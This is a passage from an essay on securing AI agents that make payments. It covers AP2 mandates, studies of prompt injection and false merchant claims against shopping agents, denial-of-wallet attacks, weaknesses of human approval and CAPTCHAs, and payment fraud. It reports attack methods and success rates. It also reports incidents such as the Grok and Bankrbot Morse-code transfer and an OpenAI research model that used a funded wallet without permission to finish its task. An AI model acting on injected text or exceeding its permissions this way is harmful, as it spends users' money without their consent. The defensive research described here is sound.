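If the baker doesn't want to wait, she can approve limits in advance. The trusted surface shows her "open" mandates, which might allow one scale for up to €60 from either of two shops. They include the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them, and AP2 recommends that they expire as soon as the task allows. Once she has left, the agent fills a cart and signs the final, "closed" mandates with its own key. The merchant and the credential provider check whether the purchase is within her limits. If they can't tell, they can still ask for her approval.

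When the baker is present, the attacker's purchase goes through only if she approves it on a screen he doesn't control. When she is away, the hijacked agent can sign any purchase her limits allow, and the attacker again pays nothing.

### Limits in place of prevention

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and requires implementers to treat every language model and agent as a potential attacker. If injected text makes the agent choose a bad product, checks by the other parties should keep the financial and logical harm "strictly bounded".

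This is a much more promising defense against injection than a fee. If the baker allows €60 for a €40 scale, a hijacked agent might spend €60 on something useless, but it can't use the mandate to send €1,840 to a stranger. A fee would leave the whole account exposed and add to the loss.

The limit may fail if only the agent enforces it. AP2 forbids an agent to approve overlapping purchases under one open mandate unless it has a receipt showing that the earlier one failed. But a hijacked agent may break this rule, and the security document allows credential providers and payment processors to reject overlapping purchases but doesn't require them to. If none of them does, several €60 purchases could go through under a single €60 limit.

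The mandate also has to contain limits. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) reports that AP2's sample agent for purchases with the user present created mandates with no limits, and that the accompanying software treats an empty list of limits as satisfied. This matters less when the user approves the final cart, but she is then the only check on what the agent chose.

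When something goes wrong, the mandates and receipts help establish what happened. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) points out that they can show what information each participant received, which is useful in a dispute but doesn't stop a purchase the user never approved.

### Valid signatures on the wrong purchase

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) tested what merchants and other attackers can do to a shopping agent without forging a signature. They built the agent on the first version of AP2 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model and gave it one task, to find basketball shoes for outdoor use. They ran ten trials under each of three conditions. With ordinary product descriptions, the agent never ranked an irrelevant product first. When one description contained a hidden instruction, the agent ranked that product first in all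 ten trials, and in six of them the ranking clearly contradicted the user's request. In the third condition, the user was the attacker and tried to obtain other customers' data, which the agent disclosed in two trials.

The experiment was small, with one task and one model, and it measured rankings rather than completed purchases. A user who saw the cart could still have refused it, but if she had accepted the agent's first choice, every mandate would have been valid.

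Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, looked at version 0.2 more broadly. They listed 48 threats, from manipulated product data to stolen keys and missing records, and scored each one in up to five ways of setting up the system. The score averages a standard rating of a software flaw's severity with a rating of how much an agent's features, such as its autonomy and use of tools, make it worse. The result is multiplied by 0.97 because the attacks had been demonstrated but not seen in real use. For text that corrupts what the agent reads before anyone signs, the two ratings were 8.3 and 6.5, which gives

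(8.3 + 6.5)/2 × 0.97 ≈ 7.2.

Scores of 7 or more count as high, and eight threats reached that level in at least one setup. Reusing one mandate for several purchases scored 6.3 with a single agent and 6.7 with several agents working together. The scores are expert judgments of severity and don't measure how often an attack would succeed. Aviv and colleagues found no complete public AP2 system to test, so they demonstrated the eight high-risk threats on one they built.

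In one of their scenarios, an attacker raises a limit before the user signs it. The user wants a camera for at most $50 and plans to be away during the purchase. The merchant's terms allow a final charge of up to $80, and a component that should flag the discrepancy misses it after a careless software update. The trusted surface presents the $80 maximum as a margin for checkout, and the user approves it. The merchant then charges $80 for the $50 camera. All the signatures are valid, and the charge is within the limit the user signed.

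Aviv and colleagues recommend that fixed code, not a model, compare the limit with the user's request, and that the display show the exact maximum. A fee for signing would not have helped in their scenario, because the user's side would have paid it and the merchant would still have gained $30.

In the largest of the three studies, Louck and colleagues ran Google's unmodified sample code for version 0.2. A dishonest merchant controlled the text of its product listings, while the user and her wallet provider were honest. The table shows the results for three families of attack and the effect of A-VIP, a defense the researchers designed.

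| What the merchant's text changes | Scenarios | Success rate | With the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose payment details the agent looks up | 50 | 90% | Blocked |
| The contents, price or payee of the cart | 50 | 56% | Blocked |
| Which of the displayed products the agent chooses | 90 | 73.3% | Referred to the user |

These rates are for small, inexpensive Gemini models in the line that the sample code uses by default, and they depend heavily on the attacks' wording. Louck and colleagues revised the attacks over three rounds, and the first round succeeded only 32% of the time for payment details and 14% for the cart. The third rate comes from a newer model than the other two. On the older model, the same attack worked 23.3% of the time. The rates therefore show what a persistent attacker could achieve against these models, not what an average listing would do.

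### False claims that contain no instruction

In the third family, the merchant's listing contains a false statement about a product rather than an instruction to the agent. For instance, it might say that the cheaper of two suitable items is no longer available, so the agent recommends the more expensive one.

Developers train models to ignore commands that appear in documents and web pages, and this training can work well. When the merchant's text directly instructed the agent to promote a product, recent Claude Opus models obeyed in only 3% to 4% of 90 scenarios, although two of xAI's Grok models obeyed in more than half. But a claim that an item has sold out contains no command to ignore. The agent also can't disregard everything merchants write, because it needs them to tell it what they sell and what is in stock, and an item that really has sold out should change what it buys. As with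 the email that said a department head had approved a refund, the agent can't tell from the text whether the claim is true.

Across 27 models from six organizations, the false claim worked in 71.8% of trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted on a false claim in nine of 32 scenarios and on an instruction in seven of 90, though the two sets of scenarios differed. Claude Opus 5 never acted on the claim in this test, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did so 3% of the time. In a related test, Opus 5 avoided the unfamiliar expensive brand, suggested a third product or checked availability with the merchant. Checking with the merchant won't help much if the merchant is lying.

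Louck and colleagues also tried the claim on Google's consumer assistant. The assistant rejected it in all eight trials when they pasted it into the chat, but followed it in all 12 trials when it retrieved the same sentence from a web page. An otherwise identical page without the claim never changed the assistant's recommendation. The assistant was evidently better protected against text that users typed than against text it found on the web, which is where merchants' text comes from.

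### What the defense can check

A-VIP checks the transaction and mostly ignores the wording of listings. To protect payment details, it lets the agent present only the current session. The wallet provider identifies the user from that session and issues a single-use token, so the agent can no longer request details by naming a person.

To protect the cart, A-VIP records each listing as the agent displays it. It then rejects a cart if an item wasn't displayed, a price has changed, the total doesn't add up or the money would go to someone other than the displayed merchant. These checks only do arithmetic and compare identities, and they produced no false alarms in the tests.

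Structural checks can't detect a false claim about stock, because the resulting cart contains a real product at its displayed price. They rejected none of 68 carts from successful attacks of this kind. A-VIP therefore compares the price with that of the cheapest product that meets the request, and asks the user before spending more. This comparison flagged all 68. In 24 legitimate cases where the expensive product was the right choice, A-VIP asked unnecessarily in all 16 without a stated budget and in none of the eight with one.

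The outcome is less clear when a steered purchase falls within a generous budget. Louck and colleagues write in one place that a stated budget makes confirmation unnecessary, and in another that such purchases still go to the user. If a budget does remove the need for confirmation, a merchant could steer the agent to any purchase within it. The rule would also miss a worthless product that was the cheapest on offer, and it depends on the user reading the confirmation request before answering.

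Ordinary AP2 limits also help if someone sets them. In a separate test of false claims about the transaction itself, a list of permitted payees stopped all 634 attempts to redirect the money, and a maximum equal to the requested price stopped all 534 attempts to inflate it. Neither limit caught the 597 extra items that merchants added without changing the total, but A-VIP's comparison with the listing did.

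### Attacks that aim to run up a bill

Some attackers want the victim to spend money even if none of it goes to the attacker. Security researchers call this a denial-of-wallet attack. The idea comes from cloud computing, where customers pay for each use of a service and an attacker can run up a customer's bill by triggering the service repeatedly.

Agents are vulnerable because each tool result stays in the prompt. Model providers charge by the token, so the user pays for the same result on every later call. If the first prompt has *P* tokens and each result adds *T*, then *N* calls process a total of

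*NP* + ½*N*(*N* − 1)*T*

tokens. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens, results of 200 tokens and 20 calls, the total is 58,000. If an attacker controls one of the tools and pads each result to 5,000 tokens, it rises to 970,000, about 17 times as many. He can increase it further by making the results look incomplete, so that the agent keeps calling the tool.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, measured this in 243 runs with models from six families. In the most extreme run, the model processed 14,293 times as many input tokens as in its first call. The most expensive attack cost $3.40 at list prices, while no normal session cost more than 2.5 cents. That is a small loss, but an agent that runs all day could have many such sessions. Zhang and colleagues did not study how often attackers gain control of a tool or what would motivate them.

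Charging for each consequential action would give this kind of attacker another way to waste the user's money. Suppose a prankster makes the baker's agent send 100 harmless emails to an outsider. The emails alone would be a nuisance, but a €1 fee on each would cost her €100, so most of the harm would come from the fee.

Zhang and colleagues instead limit the prompt's size and growth, the number of repeated calls and total spending before each new call to the model. These limits stopped all 41 attacks in replays. Few developers seem to use such limits. Of 95 randomly chosen public code repositories for connecting agents to tools, 17 had at least one such limit, and only one limited cost. The program that runs the agent may have its own limits, however, and Zhang and colleagues argue that limits belong there.

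### Mistaken payments in 2026

Some agents have already sent large sums to the wrong people. On May 4, 2026, an attacker used a Morse code message on X to trick two linked systems, xAI's chatbot Grok and a trading agent called Bankrbot. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) reports that they transferred 3 billion tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000. Grok reportedly decoded the message into a public reply, which Bankrbot treated as an order. The attacker did not need to steal the wallet's private key, according to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*. TodayOnChain's *How one trader used morse code to trick Grok* reports that he later returned most of the money.

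A fee on the transfer would not have stopped this attack if Bankrbot could have paid it from the same wallet. Even a $1,000 fee would have added less than 1% to the loss.

An agent can also make an expensive mistake without a hidden command. In February 2026, a developer gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet with $50,000 in the cryptocurrency SOL and told it to turn this into $1 million. Strangers then created a token in its name and gave it some. When a user on X asked for 4 SOL to pay for a relative's medical treatment, the agent sent him all of those tokens, worth about $250,000, ForkLog reported. *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (Sikder, 2026) reports that the agent had meant to send a thousandth as many. Those would have been worth about $250. A flat fee would have been the same for both amounts, but a $1,000 limit on each transfer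 would have allowed the intended gift and blocked the mistaken one.

Similar problems may be reaching ordinary bank accounts. In *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts*, Bonk (2026) cites sources at several US banks who say that agents have taken actions in accounts independently of their users' instructions.

An agent can also spend money without permission when nobody has injected a command. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that on June 26, 2026, an internal research model at OpenAI needed to test a cryptocurrency trading app it was working on. The test was to run on Sepolia, a practice version of the Ethereum network that charges fees in test tokens, which have little real value. The model tried to get free tokens and failed, so it used a funded wallet without permission to cover the fee and finish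 its task.

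## Human effort and attention as the cost

When a user pays each fee by hand, looking at what she is paying for protects her more than the amount does. A service could therefore drop the fee and require her attention instead. Many agents already show an approval prompt before certain actions, and a stricter service could make the user type a phrase, wait for a countdown or solve a puzzle. Unlike the burden of a fee, the burden of these steps doesn't depend on how much money she has.

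### Presence and thought

Effort can show that a person is present, and it can make that person think about the action, but a requirement can easily do only one of these. Suppose the baker has to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to tell people from programs, before her agent pays the flour supplier. If software can't solve the puzzle, the solution shows that someone is there, but she has been thinking about the puzzle instead of the payment. A ten-second countdown gives her time to read, but it isn't evidence of a person because software can wait too.

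| Requirement | Is it evidence that a person is present? | What does it make her think about? |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking "Approve" | Only if the agent can't click it | Possibly nothing |
| Waiting ten seconds | No | The payment, if she uses the time to read |
| Typing "CONFIRM" | Only if the agent can't type there | The word "CONFIRM" |
| Typing the payee and the amount | Only if the agent can't type there | The payee and the amount |
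| Solving an image puzzle | Only while software fails at it | The puzzle |

Requiring evidence that the user is present can stop a hijacked agent from acting alone. But the agent can still ask her to approve the attacker's transfer, and her answer would provide that evidence. The protection then depends on whether she reads the request and sees that it is wrong.

### Habituation to warnings

Security researchers studied this problem long before agents existed, because computers already showed people more warnings than they cared to read. People respond less to something they have seen many times, an effect psychologists call habituation.

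An early remedy was to keep changing the dialog. In *Improving Security Decisions with Polymorphic and Audited Dialogs* (2007), Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salazar tested an email program that asked users for context before they opened a risky attachment. The program kept changing the form of the answer it required and made users wait before they could give it. Users took significantly fewer unjustified risks than with ordinary dialogs, and were almost as willing to take justified ones. But the program also gave users guidance, so the changing dialogs may not explain the whole effect.

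*Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014) compared making people wait with making them type. Participants answered the same pop-up dialog repeatedly, until the text in one field changed to something that called for a different response. With a plain dialog, the share of people who responded to the change was about a third as large after heavy repetition as after light repetition. More people responded when the dialog made them wait, but this advantage also shrank with repetition. When people had to interact with the field itself, for example by typing out its text, repetition did not reduce the share who responded.

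The task was artificial, and nobody stood to lose anything by getting it wrong. Still, the result suggests that a typed confirmation can remain effective despite habituation if the user types the information that matters. Typing "CONFIRM" before every transfer would not meet that condition, because the word is the same whoever gets the money.

### One dangerous command per session

Human approval has turned out to be a weak check on agent actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with 1,053 paid professional testers recruited by a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it would not have run anything dangerous.

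Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Such an approval is weak evidence that a command is genuine. The testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands. Even if people approved every genuine command, by Bayes' rule an approval would multiply the odds that a command is genuine by only 1/0.864, or about 1.16. Odds of 99 to 1 would rise to about 115 to 1. An approval given after 50 prompts would raise them only to about 104 to 1.

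Fatigue seems to explain only part of this. The refusal rate fell by more than two-thirds over a long session, but even early on, about 83% of testers approved the command. They may have already been in the habit of clicking "yes" from their ordinary work, or may not have understood what the command would do. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, who may have differed in other ways.

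The testers may have been careless because they weren't working on their own projects and had no files of their own to lose. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published the study to justify replacing most of these prompts with its own automated review. The exact rate may not hold elsewhere, but the real rate would have to be many times higher before an approval became strong evidence.

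### Commands and plans

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%. Anthropic thinks many users click through reflexively, but a high approval rate doesn't prove this. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless and useful, a perfectly careful user would approve 97% of them. The experiment is much better evidence of carelessness because it included commands that everyone should have refused.

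Users are far more critical of plans than of commands, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. A plan usually comes before the work starts, when the user can still easily change its direction, and it describes the work in terms she can judge, whereas a command is a technical detail that appears while she is trying to get something done.

However, the 39% rejection rate doesn't measure how often users catch bad plans. Users may reject a good plan because they have thought of a better one, and nobody has counted the bad plans among the 61% that users accepted. Plans may also be wrong more often than commands. An experiment that put a harmful step into some plans, as the vendor did with commands, could show whether people examine plans more closely than commands.

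More effort can't help if the prompt leaves out the information the user needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) analyzed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, and the approval prompt was uninformative in 31 reports. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the command runs whatever code the file contains. A user could type out the whole command without learning that it would delete her records.

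In 80 reports, the agent's actions had gone through on automatic approval, which seems to be common. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code's users have at some point bypassed permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed. These users resemble people who decide the agent's help isn't worth a fee, except that refusing a fee stops the action, while switching off the prompts lets every action through, including an attacker's. A more tedious prompt could therefore make users less safe if they respond by turning it off.

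### Rules that users write in advance

Letting users decide in advance can reduce the number of prompts. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and errands. The agent proposed the same 18 actions to everyone. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

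One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model had allowed eight harmless actions in advance, and participants decided the other ten. The third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Write rules first |
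|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Share of unrequested actions approved when prompted | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Share of unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

The people who wrote rules blocked the smallest share of unrequested actions. After adjustment for the particular actions and their order, their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the people who approved each action individually. It was also about 14.5 points lower than the second group's, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

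The rules had little effect because most of them postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Even for private information, where every action in the simulation went beyond the task, 23 of 35 people chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". When prompted, participants approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. They had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 that went through in this group.

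People who saw 11 prompts did not judge them better than people who saw 18, which suggests that fatigue wasn't the whole problem. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because people who had chosen "never" for a category didn't get prompts about it, so more of the prompts may have gone to people with permissive views. Yan could not determine why the approval rate was higher. Some participants may have felt that they had already dealt with the risk by writing a rule.

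The last 19 people in the rule-writing group also joined after random assignment had ended. But when Yan left out the later recruits, the gap between the rule writers and the people who approved everything grew to 25 points.

Individual approvals in this experiment were more informative than those of Anthropic's testers. In the group asked to approve every action, participants allowed 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the unrequested ones. An approval therefore multiplied the odds that an action was necessary by about 2.3, compared with at most 1.16 in the Anthropic study. Participants may have done better because each prompt described the data, recipient or amount involved in plain language, and because they saw at most 18 prompts and spent an average of eight seconds on each. But the two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, and a factor of 2.3 is still modest.

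Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Among people who had to approve each action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, but only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was traveling. The tasks did not include the call, but someone about to fly may well want it once the agent suggests it. A request for approval can therefore create an intention the user didn't have before. This makes it hard to say how many unrequested actions users should refuse, and an attacker could exploit it by making an action sound helpful.

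Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so a survey of satisfied users would not have revealed the difference in protection.

### Puzzles for people that software can solve

A CAPTCHA's value depends on people solving it better than software does, and they no longer reliably do. It was also not designed to make people think about a payment.

In June 2026, *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten kinds of interactive CAPTCHA, such as dragging a slider into place or clicking icons in a given order. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90% on uncluttered pages with ordinary settings. *HLL* then added checks on how the model reached its answer, for example whether its clicks and drags were consistent with working on the puzzle. On the eight kinds of puzzle with these checks, Opus 4.6's score fell from 88% to 24%, and the best model, Gemini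 3.1 Pro, scored 45%. In *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a test of 4,000 puzzles, people solved 94% and three commercial models solved between 49% and 69%.

Stronger models have appeared since. In September 2026, GPT-6 completed all 48 levels of *I'm Not a Robot*, a web game of increasingly absurd CAPTCHA tasks, according to *GPT-6击穿48道地狱级验证码，最聪明的AI，遇上最笨的人类* (爱范儿, 2026). The levels include parking a car and drawing a perfect circle, but the game doesn't protect any real site. The same month, *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) reported that an agent described in an Anthropic security report had failed a CAPTCHA that asked for the shape that didn't match the others. According to an account quoted in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026), the Claude model kept re-examining the images until the puzzle expired.

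Software's performance on CAPTCHAs appears uneven, so a single failure doesn't show that a CAPTCHA is dependable. 爱范儿 also cites a 2023 comparison in which programs solved several common types with 85% to 100% accuracy, while people managed 50% to 85%. Making these types harder would exclude people before it excluded software. Anubis's computational puzzles had a similar problem, since they took longer for browsers to solve than for scrapers.

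An attacker whose software fails to solve a CAPTCHA can pay a service where people solve it. The solution then shows that somebody was present, but not that it was the baker. Checking mouse movements doesn't help, because a person at the service is moving the mouse. A CAPTCHA that stopped every agent would also stop the baker's own agent, even when it was doing exactly what she asked.

### Written effort on a job site

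A service could ask the user for effort more closely related to the action, such as writing a sentence to explain why she wants to make the payment. A vague or copied answer might be a warning sign, but language models can easily write plausible explanations.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured how this kind of effort changed in applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers apply by naming a price and writing a short proposal. Their data covers about 61,000 job posts and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

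They estimated effort from the time between a worker's first click on a job post and his application. To measure the signal, they had a language model score proposals from 0 to 18, based mostly on how closely each one fit the job. A worker who copied almost all the text from another of his applications got no credit for fit.

Before ChatGPT, the proposals worked much like education in Spence's job market. Workers who spent more time on an application wrote more tailored proposals, even when comparing applications by the same worker. Workers who made more effort were also more likely to complete the job successfully if hired. A proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering his price by about $26.

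The relationship had largely broken down by the spring of 2024. The average score had risen from 5.2 to 7.5, although workers spent less time on each application. Employers now valued a one-standard-deviation improvement at about $15, and the score no longer predicted whether a hired worker would complete the job. Before ChatGPT, proposals that took twice as long scored about 0.6 points higher, but among proposals that workers generated with the site's own AI tool, those that took twice as long scored about 0.7 points lower.

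Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which proposals carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than before and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures are estimates of the effect of losing the signal completely, since employers in the real market still gave proposals some weight in 2024.

Language models don't necessarily make every selection process worse. *Labor market signals* (2026), a study of cover letters, found that the models mostly improved standardized passages that had little influence on interview invitations, though it still concludes that letters became less informative. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright (2026) use a theoretical model to show that applicants' access to AI can either increase or decrease an evaluator's mistakes. Mistakes may decrease, for instance,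 when an employer cares about an idea that a good applicant couldn't express well without AI.

A payment service, however, needs to know whether the user wants the payment. A well-written explanation isn't enough to show this, because a hijacked agent can produce a specific, fluent reason for paying a stranger. Preventing the agent from filling in the text box would solve that problem, but the user could still paste in an explanation from another model, just as many freelancers stopped writing their own proposals. That would show that she was present, but not that she had thought about the payment.

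Before ChatGPT, employers placed a high value on evidence that a worker had engaged with the particular job, but no measurable value on general qualities such as clear English, even though both took effort. They could learn little about a particular application from effort that would suit any job. This suggests that a general test of diligence would be weak evidence that the baker wants to pay €1,840 to a certain account.

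### Spending the user's attention

The most promising kind of effort makes the user supply a fact about the action. Before a large transfer, a service could ask a baker whom she is paying and how much, without showing her what her agent has entered. If an injected command has replaced her flour supplier with a stranger, her answer won't match the transfer and the service can stop it. Asking her to copy the recipient's name from the screen would be a weaker check, because she could type the stranger's name without considering whether it was the right one.

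This resembles the typed dialogs that stayed effective despite repetition in the 2014 experiment, but it goes further. It would also need testing against ordinary mistakes, since people forget exact amounts and know companies by names that don't appear on the companies' bank accounts. A strict comparison could block many genuine payments.

Changing the question can help keep the user from answering automatically. The service might ask for the payee one time and the purpose of the payment the next. Changing only the color or layout would give the user less reason to think about the transfer. Too much variety is risky, though, because someone who expects a different dialog each time may find it harder to recognize a fake one.

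Such questions also have to be rare. In a preliminary study reported in *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026), one participant said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself." For that participant, so much checking would have taken more effort than the agent's help was worth.

Zhou and colleagues looked for a better balance between having users check every step and having them check only at the end. They modeled how long users take to confirm a step, find an error, correct it and redo the work that depended on it, then placed confirmations where they would save the most time. In an experiment where 48 people had to repair agents' mistakes, intermediate confirmations placed this way reduced the average completion time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them.

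The experiment concerned an agent's own errors, not attacks. The model also assumes that the user can redo a step, but a user can't redo a transfer after a thief has emptied the receiving account. For consequential actions, the check has to come before the action, even if checking later would save time.

Systems can make some actions less consequential, so users have fewer decisions to make in advance. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. The agent can work without asking about each command, and the user reviews the files it changed or deleted. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, the system needed fewer user interactions and matched the usual success rate. It still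 asks before an agent reads a sensitive file, since nobody can undo a leak. Yan suggests, but did not test, a short countdown during which the user can cancel a reversible action.

Payments to outsiders are harder to hold back, so the user's attention is better spent on them. If the baker's agent makes 200 small payments a day and she spends eight seconds on each, as Yan's participants did, she will spend almost half an hour a day on approvals. By the afternoon she will have seen far more than 50 prompts. If the service asks her only about payments that are unusually large or go to new recipients, she might have five a day, and could spend a full minute on each in five minutes total. The other 195 would need a safeguard that works without her attention, such as a spending limit.

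## Users who pay for the wrong action in good faith

Someone can give a payment her full attention and still approve the wrong one. If a fraudster has convinced a baker that his account belongs to her flour supplier, she will check the payment against that false belief and find nothing wrong. Likewise, a fee is evidence of intent only if the payer knows what the action is, and banks have extensive records of payments by people who didn't know what they were paying for.

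### Why a sincere mistake looks like a genuine request

People decide whether to pay a fee based on what they believe the action is worth to them. Someone who is mistaken or deceived about an action still believes it is the one she wants, so she will pay as readily as someone who is right. Her payment therefore doesn't change the odds that the action is the right one.

Suppose the baker would pay up to €5 to have her agent settle the flour invoice. She will pay a €3 fee whether the money is going to her supplier or to a fraudster she mistakes for her supplier, and she will refuse a €6 fee in both cases.

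Deception can make people more willing to pay, because the fraudster controls what the victim expects to get. Suppose 80% of ordinary customers would pay a €20 fee on a transfer, compared with 95% of fraud victims who expect the transfer to double their savings. Seeing a customer pay the fee should then lower the odds that the transfer is legitimate by a factor of 80/95, or about 0.84, so odds of 99 to 1 fall to about 83 to 1.

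The argument treats the payer's belief as fixed, and this is its weak point. A fee might make her look again, and she might then see the error. Let *q* be the share of mistaken payers who catch their error because of the fee. If *p* is still the share of genuine requesters who pay, the share of mistaken ones who pay is *p*(1 − *q*), and a payment multiplies the odds by

1/(1 − *q*).

If one mistaken payer in ten catches the error, the odds that a paid action was intended improve by a factor of only 1.11. Improving them by a factor of ten would require nine in ten to catch it. The size of the fee doesn't directly affect this calculation, so a higher fee helps only if it makes more people notice the error.

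### A $444 billion typing error

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but entered an order for $444 billion. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes in detail how this happened.

The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their total value. Each unit was worth about $7,700. A field that normally showed the basket's value should have exposed the mistake, but a data feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

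A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that traders could override. Fixed limits stopped 58 of the 349 share orders, and those 58 were worth $248 billion. The trader then clicked "OK" to confirm the rest in a final box that showed their total value, about $196 billion, which was more than 3,000 times the intended amount.

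Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares in 13 countries before a trader cancelled a mistaken order, about 14 minutes after placing it. The mistake cost the firm $48 million. The Financial Conduct Authority fined it £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it another £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2024).

A flat fee would not have helped, because it would have been the same for either order. A fee of 0.01% of the order's value would have been $5,800 for the intended sale and about $19.6 million for the one in the final box. But the trader had just clicked past the $196 billion total, so there is little reason to think a smaller number beside it would have worked better. The trader would also have been paying the fee with the bank's money.

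The trader eventually found the error in a separate system that showed the desk's overall exposure. It should have shown a position of about $1.1 billion that would gain if shares rose. Instead it showed a fast-growing $800 million position that would gain if they fell. The trader knew what figure to expect, so the discrepancy stood out. A pause before the sale might not have revealed the error, because the exposure changed only as the bank sold the shares.

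The FCA concluded that a fixed limit on the basket's total value would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013, but the London desk only got one, of $4 billion, eleven days after the error.

On some cryptocurrency networks, including Bitcoin, senders can offer a higher fee to have a transfer processed sooner, so the fee itself can be a mistake. In September 2023 the financial technology company Paxos paid a fee of about $500,000 to send roughly $2,000 worth of bitcoin. Paxos blamed a software bug, and the operator that had collected the fee returned it. Anyone who treated the fee as a signal of intent would have concluded that the sender wanted the transfer enough to pay about 250 times its value.

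### Victims who approve the transfer themselves

In authorized push payment (APP) fraud, a fraudster tricks someone into approving a transfer to him. The victim passes the bank's identity checks because she is the real customer.

UK losses to authorised push payment (APP) fraud rose 22% from a year earlier to £316 million in the first half of 2026, across 138,345 cases, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banks' trade association, gives losses for 2025 of £576 million across about 519,000 payments. The average payment was therefore about £1,110, and a £5 fee would have added less than half a percent to what the victim was already willing to send.

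In advance fee scams, a type of APP fraud, victims pay to release a lottery prize, an inheritance or a parcel of gold, or put down a deposit on a car that doesn't exist. They lost £58.4 million in 2025, 65% more than in 2024. They made about three and a half payments per case on average, so many evidently paid again after the first payment brought nothing. Victims of romance scams made nearly ten payments each on average. To a victim expecting a prize, a bank's charge for the transfer could easily seem like one more expense of getting it.

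### What a payee's name can reveal

UK banks now check the payee's name before most transfers by comparing the name the customer enters with the name on the receiving account. If the baker enters her supplier's name with a fraudster's account number, the bank can warn her that the names don't match. The UK Payment Systems Regulator's *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week* reports that this service, Confirmation of Payee, covers more than 99% of the firms that use Faster Payments, the country's main system for instant transfers.

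The check can't help if the fraudster is the person she means to pay. UK Finance makes the same distinction when it classifies APP fraud, and adding up its figures for the separate scam types shows that the two categories have developed differently.

| | Redirected payments | Dishonest payees |
|---|---|---|
| Example | A fraudster poses as a supplier and sends new account details | A fraudster sells an investment that doesn't exist |
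| Can a name check expose it? | Often | Rarely, because the name is the one the victim expects |
| Losses in 2020 | £220 million | £201 million |
| Losses in 2025 | £139 million | £437 million |

This is the pattern one would expect if name checks worked, but it doesn't prove they caused the fall in redirected payments. UK Finance also credits advertising campaigns and warnings for the decline in scams where the caller claims to be from the police or a bank. Fraudsters may also have moved to scams that the checks can't detect, since total losses rose. UK Finance thinks people who believe in an investment are likely to go ahead "regardless of warnings".

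Name checks have an important advantage over a fee because they give the payer new information. The baker can't learn from a €3 charge that the account belongs to a stranger.

### Warnings, exits and delays

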